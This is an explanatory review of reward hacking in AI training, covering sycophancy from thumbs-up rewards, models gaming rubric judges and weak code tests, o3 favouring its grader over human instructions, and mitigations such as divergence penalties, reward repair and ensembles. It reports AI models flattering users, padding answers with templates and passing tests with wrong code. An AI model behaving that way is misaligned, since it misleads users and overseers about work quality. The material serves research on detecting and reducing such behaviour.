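OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight, for things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said each change had looked beneficial by itself.

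Changes that look harmless individually can reverse a preference when a developer combines them. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.5 on an added one, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on added rewards | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20%, from one addition | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 60%, from three similar additions | 0.70 | 0.78 |

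A developer who tested each addition separately would find that honesty still paid better. With all three, training would favour flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and the launch checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and released the update.

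The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault. It relied partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which were also the source of the new reward. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot similarly passed its tests because the test runs resembled the training runs.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the numerical results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers.

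The gap between feedback and intention caused the problem here. A thumbs-up can be a sincere sign that someone enjoyed an answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer was good for them. According to the first announcement, another cause was too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A model that perfectly predicted which button each user would press would still reward flattery, and more button presses would only make it more confident. The reward weights were also wrong, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic rewards, which penalised lane changes too lightly.

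### A medical model that learned to please its judge

OpenAI's accounts don't show how true quality changed as the rewards rose. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured this in a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer medical questions, each of which came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should do. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each answer met each criterion. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

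$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An answer that meets criteria worth 3 and 2 points but misses one worth 5 therefore earns 0.5. The rubric's criteria are written in words, but a trained model is used to check whether an answer meets them, so this reward is partly learned.

Yang and colleagues tested the model every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much to use, graded the answers. Claude's score served as the gold reward and was not used in training.

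Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on science questions and when they repeated both experiments with smaller models. The table compares each model's best gold score with its average over steps 400 to 600.

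| Model size | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The 8B model's medical decline of 3 points is modest, and chance may account for some of it, since the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. The science declines are far too large to be explained this way. The 4B model lost the most in both subjects, so these runs show no consistent effect of model size.

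Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and lists of placeholders, and every science answer reached the maximum length. Criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a layout that the judge scored highly on one prompt could earn reward on the others too.

Both judges applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Over those late steps, GPT-4o mini marked about 40% of all the medical criteria as met when Claude marked them as unmet. In a criterion-by-criterion breakdown of the final answers, the share that only Claude marked as met never exceeded 3.1%. The gap between the scores therefore comes from the training judge being too generous, not from the criteria. Neither score would have revealed it if a rubric had left out something that matters to patients.

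Claude's grades can also be wrong. If Claude were always too harsh by the same amount, the whole gold curve would be lower, but that couldn't make it fall while the other curve rose. But Claude's errors might change as the answers change, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't rule that out. The empty templates are a reason to believe the decline was real, although no doctors graded the answers to confirm it.

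### Does the model learn what the grader checks?

A model can exploit a reward without representing anything about it. GPT-5.4, for example, could earn the Nerdy reward just by habitually mentioning goblins. Beigi and colleagues studied whether training on a flawed reward also teaches a model to predict which outputs will earn that reward. They used the 14B model that learned to exploit loopholes in an incomplete set of programming tests.

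Each of the three questions that gave early warning of hacking measures one part of this ability, called PRIME (proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation).

They also examined the model's activations (the internal numbers the network computes as it processes text) and the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. Two other language models scored the written reasoning and the answers to the direct questions from 0 to 5. Human annotators checked 600 examples and agreed with those scores 92% of the time on whether the ability was clearly present.

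The parts of the ability appeared one after another, all before sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues defined as a hacking rate of at least 25% in two consecutive checks.

| What appeared | Step, from activations | Step, from direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether weak tests accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how a wrong program passes | 96 | 103 |

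Sustained hacking began at about step 164. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of hacked programs as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated only 14% as correct and identified 74% as wrong. In one sorting task, the model at first sorted the list. Later it submitted an object that counts as equal to anything and described this as a valid answer. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not sort the list but would still pass the tests.

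About a third of the explanations of loopholes that the model gave when questioned directly were missing from its written reasoning, so that reasoning understated what the model could do.

The direct questions also have a weakness. They mention a "limited proxy evaluator" and ask how a program might pass it without doing the task, so a model that had only become better at reading code would also answer them better. Beigi and colleagues got more informative results by changing the reward. At about step 180, they copied the model and continued training each copy on a different reward. When they closed two of the three loopholes, hacking shifted to the third, and the model's ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use.

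When the researchers switched a copy of the model to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. Its answers to the direct questions hardly changed. After 80 steps on the complete tests, they brought back the flawed ones, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The correct reward had nearly stopped the hacking without removing the model's ability to hack. Random rewards weakened that ability, but the model learned nothing useful from them.

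To test whether the ability contributed to hacking, Beigi and colleagues removed part of it from the activations. For each of its three parts, they averaged the activations for questions that the model answered well and subtracted the average for those it answered badly. The result is a direction $v$ in the space of activations. They then removed the component of each activation $h$ along that direction:

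$$h' = h - \alpha \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

$\alpha$ sets how much to remove. With $\alpha = 1$, $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. Removing all three directions cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Accuracy on programming problems without an evaluator fell only slightly, from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction associated with successful coding reduced it to 44%.

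This is good evidence that the directions play a part in hacking, but Beigi and colleagues don't present removing them as a cure. Removing them also reduced the number of programs that passed the weak tests and some of the complete ones, and it increased ordinary failures. A model can also have the ability without using it. In a comparison of smaller models, an instruction-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 8B scored highest on the direct questions but hacked less than the other instruction-trained models.

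The main limitation here is that the reward was a set of code tests, not a learned model. A loophole in a test suite is easy to describe, and a model that can program can work it out. The errors of a learned reward may not be so easy to describe. OpenAI's staff had to investigate to discover that one of their rewards favoured goblins, and it is unclear whether a model trained on that reward would represent this fact any better than they did.

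### Is reward the model's goal?

A model can predict what a grader will accept without aiming for it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning won't generally produce one.

His argument starts from what reward does during training. In the simplest policy gradient method, the family to which PPO belongs, each update changes the network's adjustable numbers $\theta$ by

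$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer to prompt $x$, $\eta$ is a step size and $A$ measures how much better the answer scored than expected. The gradient is the direction of change that would make the same answer more likely. Reward only determines how far to move and whether to move along the gradient or against it, and the network does not receive the reward as an input.

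Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is processing trash and cans, so training strengthens whatever computations led it to pick up trash. Computations about the button didn't contribute, so training doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no trained tendency to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because rewarding itself for pressing buttons would train it to stop putting trash away.

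One objection is that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, so it should favour those that seek reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours seeking reward, the goal and red objects. The CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for getting the coin but learned to run to the right, is a real example. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that care mainly about doing so.

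The model's mentions of goblins fit his view. They appeared even without the Nerdy instructions, where they earned no Nerdy reward, and a model pursuing reward would have had little reason to produce them there. Still, the model might have been pursuing reward and misjudged where goblins would earn it.

Whether the learner has reward as its goal matters less in practice for Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner, because PPO keeps pushing it towards whatever its ISR model scores too highly either way. An agent that plans by choosing the future with the highest predicted reward, as in Ngo and colleagues' example, has reward as its goal by design. Turner restricts his main claim to methods such as PPO, which don't plan with a model of the world. He wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed language models that learn from text before reinforcement learning.

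Others think even the narrower claim goes too far. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a LessWrong question, records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO's training rule is also simple, but that doesn't limit what the trained network computes. PPO could produce a network that has learned to work out what will earn reward in each new task, because this skill would be useful in many tasks.

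That possibility is more plausible for language models, because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts. Turner accepts this point in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. But he argues that the hacking seen so far mostly consists of unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to tests into a program. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

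Beigi and colleagues' results are consistent with both views. Their model stopped hacking when hacking no longer earned reward, and resumed when it did again. An agent that sought reward would behave this way, but so would one that did not seek reward and whose habits were changed by training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran a more direct test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They gave OpenAI's o3 beliefs about what its users, its developers and its grader preferred, and examined what it did when these conflicted. In Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured the grader over human instructions, and did so more as training went on. This is harder for Turner to explain than a hard-coded test answer, because the experiment separated the grader's preferences from the instructions. It still falls short of what he has said would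 prove him wrong, which is a model that, after ordinary training, chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

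## What reduces the damage?

Developers can try to limit the harm from a flawed reward without knowing whether a model like o3 wants reward. They can keep the policy close to behaviour people already trust, keep correcting the reward as the policy changes, or treat the reward as uncertain and train more cautiously. Each approach has reduced hacking in experiments, but each requires something a designer may not have.

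### Staying close to a trusted policy

The usual safeguard for language models is a KL penalty. Training maximises the learned reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this total multiplies the starting probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An answer that the starting model almost never gives therefore needs a very high learned reward to become common.

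The three actions have true rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and proxy rewards (1, 0.5, 2), so the proxy badly overrates the last one. The starting policy chooses them with probabilities (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) and earns a true reward of 0.745. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1$, the last action's probability rises only to 3%, and the true reward rises to 0.79. With $\lambda = 0.2$, its probability reaches 73% and the true reward falls to 0.26. The penalty works if it is strong enough, but a designer can't determine how strong that is from the proxy reward alone.

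Eisenstein and colleagues note that a KL penalty doesn't directly address the reward model's errors. It also doesn't guarantee that the reward model is scoring answers similar to those it was trained on, because the answers people compared for its training data often came from a different model. Developers also want the policy to move away from its starting point when the improvement is real.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the penalty. One is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a policy does something its reference policy rarely does. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of a policy's discounted visits in which it takes action $a$ in state $s$. These are its visit counts, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

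$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

Suppose a policy always takes an action that the base policy takes 1% of the time. Its KL divergence is 4.6 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 99. If the base policy takes the action only 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence rises to 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence to 999. This difference matters most for the rare, hugely overrated answers that Kwa and colleagues showed could make a limit on KL divergence ineffective. A policy that gives one-in-a-million answers 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

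### Small changes that add up

The other change is to compare how often the trained and base policies visit each state, instead of comparing their action probabilities. The standard penalty measures how differently the two policies would act in each state the agent reaches, so it can miss small differences that accumulate. In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulation, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy stayed close to it by this measure, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

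In an invented example, one walker goes left or right with equal probability at every step, and another goes left 55% of the time. Their action probabilities differ by only 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the second walker is on average 100 steps further left, about three times the usual spread of either walker's position. Comparing where the walkers end up clearly shows a change that barely affects a penalty averaged over steps.

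The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the whole answer counts as one action and nothing follows it. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the distinction to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### What the bound promises

Their main theorem limits how much true reward a policy can lose. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards there. With $\Delta\hat J$ and $\Delta J$ for the changes in average proxy and true reward per step,

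$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta \hat J}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Measured in standard deviations, the proxy is $\rho$ times the true reward plus an error that has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ and is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. A change in visit counts can raise the average error by at most that standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so any further increase in the proxy must come from the true reward.

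In the three-action example the correlation is 0.73. The table applies the bound to three policies that depart from the base policy.

| New policy | Change in proxy reward | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) | +0.05 | 0.04 | At least +0.015 | +0.05 |
| (0.5, 0.39, 0.11) | +0.15 | 1.02 | At least −0.055 | −0.05 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +1.235 | 99 | At least −0.85 | −0.745 |

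Only the first policy has a guaranteed improvement, although it has the smallest gain in proxy reward. Training on the proxy minus $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$ favors policies like this one. If no policy has a positive bound, the best choice is to stay at the base policy, so the method can avoid reward hacking without improving anything. It also needs a value for $\rho$, which a designer without the true reward can only estimate.

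### Five experiments with the penalty

Visit counts are hard to calculate in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the divergence. They kept retraining this network as the policy changed. Tien and colleagues used a similar network that was fixed in advance, which may help explain why their penalty made the robot perform worse.

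Three of the five environments came from Pan and colleagues' work. One of these, the glucose simulation, was changed so that the true reward measured the patient's health and the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the tomato grid, a robot waters plants, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table shows median true reward over five seeds. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

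| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

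Either the KL penalty on actions or the chi-squared penalty prevented the worst results. In the COVID and glucose simulations, the KL penalty brought essentially no improvement over the base policy. The chi-squared penalty closed most of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward for glucose. For the language model, the two penalties scored about the same, given how much the KL results varied between seeds.

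These results are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. A designer who can't measure true reward would have to choose the strength some other way. The chi-squared penalty on visit counts did well over a wider range of strengths, which makes a bad choice less likely. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes the aim as staying "in distribution" and acknowledges that the ordinary KL penalty seems to work reasonably well for language models.

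All of these penalties depend on the reference policy. In the COVID simulation, the chi-squared penalty closed only about a tenth of the performance gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, perhaps because good policies there differ greatly from the reference. Like the anomaly detectors that Pan and colleagues tested, the penalty measures how unusual a policy is, regardless of whether it is harmful. If the reference takes the best action only 1% of the time, always taking that action incurs the same penalty as always taking an equally rare bad one. If the reference never takes the best action, the chi-squared penalty for taking it is infinite.

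### Why a frozen reward is easier to hack

More feedback can correct the reward itself. Christiano and colleagues concluded from the endless rallies in Pong that people should give feedback while the agent is learning. The following year, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when a reward model that has already worked stops changing.

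In one study, agents first imitated an expert's play on nine Atari games, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. In the longest version, the reward model received 500 comparisons at the start and another 6,300 during training. A program that knew the game score supplied most of them.

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score collapsed.

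When the reward model keeps learning, a loophole tends to close soon after the agent finds it. The exploit appears in the next batch of clips, the annotator prefers other clips, and the reward model learns to give the exploit a lower reward. A frozen model has been corrected only for the loopholes that the first agent found, and a second agent can learn in a different order and find others. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score even with continuing feedback, especially when some labels were wrong, but persistent hacking only with frozen models.

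Continued feedback takes a lot of human time, though. The researchers estimate that a person comparing clips provides only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Human judgment can also make the results worse. On Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's comparisons. The annotators were supposed to judge only what each clip showed, but they tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Like the owners who praised their virtual dogs for being on the path, they were rewarding effort. This created "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour because it was rewarded.

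Continued feedback also can't fix an error that the person doesn't notice, such as the claw in front of the camera. Even when the person notices the error, feedback doesn't always fix it. Tien and colleagues' policy, for example, stayed poor through 50 rounds of correct comparisons.

### Repairing a reward instead of replacing it

A designer can often write down a reward that is mostly right. Learning a new one from comparisons throws that knowledge away. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written proxy and learn a correction $g$ to add to it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), repeats four steps:

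1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is just the proxy.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from a reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run they prefer in each pair.
4. Fit the correction to all the comparisons so far.

Comparing a policy's behaviour with ordinary behaviour is a good way to expose any hack it has found, but the comparison doesn't show how to fix the reward. Suppose the proxy gives 10 to a run where a car blocks the on-ramp and 6 to one where it merges, and a person comparing the two prefers the merge. Adding 6 to the merge's reward would reverse the order, but so would subtracting 6 from the reward for blocking the ramp.

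PBRR favours subtraction, on the theory that most hacks come from a proxy that is too generous to something. Writing $g(\tau)$ for the total correction over a run $\tau$, it minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{proxy right}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{proxy wrong}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for failing to predict the person's choices. The middle term discourages changes to the rewards of pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. For pairs it ranked wrongly, the last term discourages changes to the preferred run's reward, so most of the correction is to the other run's reward. Both $\lambda$s shrink from round to round, so the comparisons can override the theory if it is mistaken.

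The last two terms matter because the reference policy may be mediocre. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed them, the repaired reward gave too much credit to the reference policy's bad actions, and performance fell and became much less stable.

### What the repair guarantees

One of their theorems shows that when rewards are linear in known features of a run, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But the theorem applies to a variant that sometimes explores with other pairs of policies, and the researchers could not run that variant in their complex environments.

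Another theorem covers the tested version. If the policy is the same in two successive rounds, it must be at least as good as the reference policy. If the reference policy were better, the person would have preferred its runs in the previous round, and the repaired reward would have to rank those runs higher too. The old policy would then no longer be the best under that reward, so training would have changed it.

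The proof needs strong assumptions. Training must find the best policy, the person must compare every pair of runs without error, and the repaired reward must fit all the answers. The person must also judge a run by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people judge whole runs this way. Their experiments don't meet these conditions, because they used simulated answers that contained random errors and depended on total reward. Even if the assumptions hold, a guarantee of matching the reference policy means little when that policy is poor.

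PBRR performed better in experiments than its theory guarantees. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on the traffic, COVID, glucose and tomato environments with three seeds each. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch, with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, and with other ways of repairing the proxy. After two corrections, PBRR performed much better than every alternative in three environments. In traffic, it matched a reward learned from scratch. It beat the reference policy in all four.

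PBRR also did at least as well as the alternatives when the reference policy was untrained and acted at random. A KL or chi-squared penalty would hold the agent close to that random behaviour, whereas PBRR uses it only for comparison. A method that learned its correction from comparisons between its own policy's runs, with no reference policy, repaired the reward less well.

The repaired reward is still a proxy after the corrections stop. Training on it for longer gave the same or better results in the traffic and COVID simulations, but performance eventually got worse in the glucose simulation.

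### A reward as evidence about intent

When nobody is available to correct the reward, the agent has to allow for errors itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations the designer anticipated, rather than as a definition of the goal. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and forgets that there might be lava.

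The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The agent works backwards from the reward it was given. If $w$ is a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights on features such as grass and dirt, its probability is

$$P(w \mid \text{given reward}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ counts how often each feature occurs when the robot follows the given reward in the training environment, and $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ is how good that behaviour would be under $w$. $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other given rewards would have done, $\beta$ reflects how skilled the robot assumes the designer is, and $P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$. There was no lava in training, so the lava count is zero whatever reward the designer picks. The weight on lava drops out of the calculation,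 so the robot learns nothing about it.

Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and crossing each dirt square subtracts 1. A short route crosses four dirt squares and one lava square, and a long route crosses eight dirt squares. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible reward values for lava.

| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 2 |
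| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| +10 | 16 | 2 |

A robot that takes its reward literally gives lava a value of 0 and drives through it. A robot that is uncertain about the true reward may still do so, because the short route through the lava averages 6 across the plausible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of those rewards. It could lose 4 points on the short route, so it takes the long one.

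The same method handles a simple form of reward misidentification. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training, and the given reward used only one of them. In the new environment, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A reward based on either sensor would have explained the training behaviour equally well, so the robot went to a target that both sensors detected. A feeding robot that treated distance and signed distance as equally plausible rewards would have a similar reason to stop at the mouth.

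In small grids where each terrain had its own label, a robot using the method reliably avoided lava. The method also worked when the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no label for lava. It did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that could label only grass, dirt and targets. The method looks for a reward that is a weighted sum of the raw measurements, and a classifier's labels are not such a sum. It therefore had to find weights that roughly explained the training behaviour and also estimate how uncertain those weights were.

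Worst-case planning makes a robot avoid good surprises too, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar things instead. The calculation also requires solving many planning problems, and it can't recover the true reward unless one of the candidates is close to it. For example, a designer who forgot about lava might also leave out any feature that could describe it.

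### When several reward models agree on a mistake

Ensembles are a more practical way to estimate uncertainty with large neural networks. A designer trains several reward models on the same feedback and combines their scores. If one model overrates an answer, the other scores can offset the error. Suppose five models score an off-topic answer 4, 0, −1, −1 and −2. The mean is 0, the median is −1, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −2.1, so all three methods remove most of the benefit of exploiting one model's error. But if all five models overrate the same answer, with scores of 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, the mean is 3.4 and even the most cautious method gives 2.9.

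Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models. They added a small training penalty that kept each model's scores near zero, because reward models can have different zero points and their scores could not otherwise be combined.

In one test, single reward models and ensembles of them each picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared each pick with a summary from the starting model. On average, a single reward model's picks won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared the same pretrained model and 90% for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score was also least likely to fall when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. However, the larger model had trained on the same feedback as the models it was judging, so it may have shared some of their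 errors. A language model that had never seen that feedback also preferred the ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

Ensembles of reward models failed when all their members gave high scores to the same feature. In the feedback data for the helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training on the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the original post. When the reward measured only factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong.

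Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data, but far from that data they may all extrapolate in the same way. Five copies of the spoon-feeding reward could all keep rising as the spoon moves behind the person's head, and their agreement would look like confidence.

Pretraining each model in an ensemble separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM*, a 2025 paper on a related design, lists several: models that share one network and differ only in their final layer, models that differ in a small set of added weights, and single models made by averaging the weights of several. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the lower-compute designs they knew of all start from the same pretrained model. Those designs therefore lack the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most.

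### Rubric dropout

Rubric dropout gets some of the variety of an ensemble from a single judge. In August 2026, Yang and colleagues tested it on the medical and science models whose gold scores had peaked and then declined. At each training step, the method removes a random share of a rubric's criteria before calculating the reward, but always keeps at least three. The judge scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

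When criteria are removed at random, a template that satisfies "well-organized" earns credit only if that criterion remains. Suppose two answers each lead the others by 4 points, one because it meets a single criterion worth 4 and the other because it meets four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2. The first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1, so training gets a steadier signal from the answer that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

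The table shows the average gold score late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

| Model size | Medical: no dropout | Medical: 30% | Medical: 50% | Science: no dropout | Science: 30% | Science: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The best scores during training hardly changed. With 50% dropout, the 8B model's gold score on science questions fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Late in training, the judge used for the reward still scored this model 29.5 points higher than the gold judge did.

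Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. The exception is the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. One run scored 26.2% and the other 23.1%, which is no better than training without dropout. Because the runs varied this much, the gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8B science model are more convincing than the small medical ones.

Removing too much of the rubric also hurts. On the 8B medical model, removing 20% to 50% of the criteria raised the late average, but removing 60% lowered it to 27.7%, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers produced an even lower average, 27.0%.

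Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens dropout. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group together. This raised the gold score by 0.8 to 2.2 points in five of the six combinations of subject and model size. For the sixth, the 4B medical model, the result depends on which of the two dropout runs is used for comparison.

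The members of an ensemble can disagree about an answer, but criterion dropout uses a single judge to score every criterion. If a style of writing inflates that judge's scores on most criteria, dropping half of the criteria leaves the style almost as well rewarded as before. Dropout also can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

### A trusted policy, a person or a measure of doubt

Developers of language models usually have a reasonable policy to stay close to, because their model can already write decent answers before reinforcement learning starts. A robot learning a new task may not have such a policy. PBRR requires much less of its reference policy, but someone has to keep answering questions. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid, the learner has a good policy when the caregiver leaves, but nobody to ask afterwards. A penalty for unusual behaviour would discourage it from walking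 in loops, but could also discourage the new routes it needs when obstacles appear.

Inverse reward design and ensembles can work without a trusted policy or a person, as long as the agent is most uncertain where its reward is wrong, which is the hardest condition to check. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could meet it in a grid with a few kinds of terrain because they could list the plausible rewards. For large reward models, disagreement within an ensemble is only a rough substitute.

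The approaches can be combined. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles gave more reward for the same KL divergence, so a designer can use an ensemble and also limit the divergence. Ensemble disagreement could also help a person decide which behaviour to check, but Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing clips this way worked no better than choosing them at random. A person who checked only the answers on which reward models disagreed could easily have missed the lists and the overlong summaries, because all the models scored them highly.
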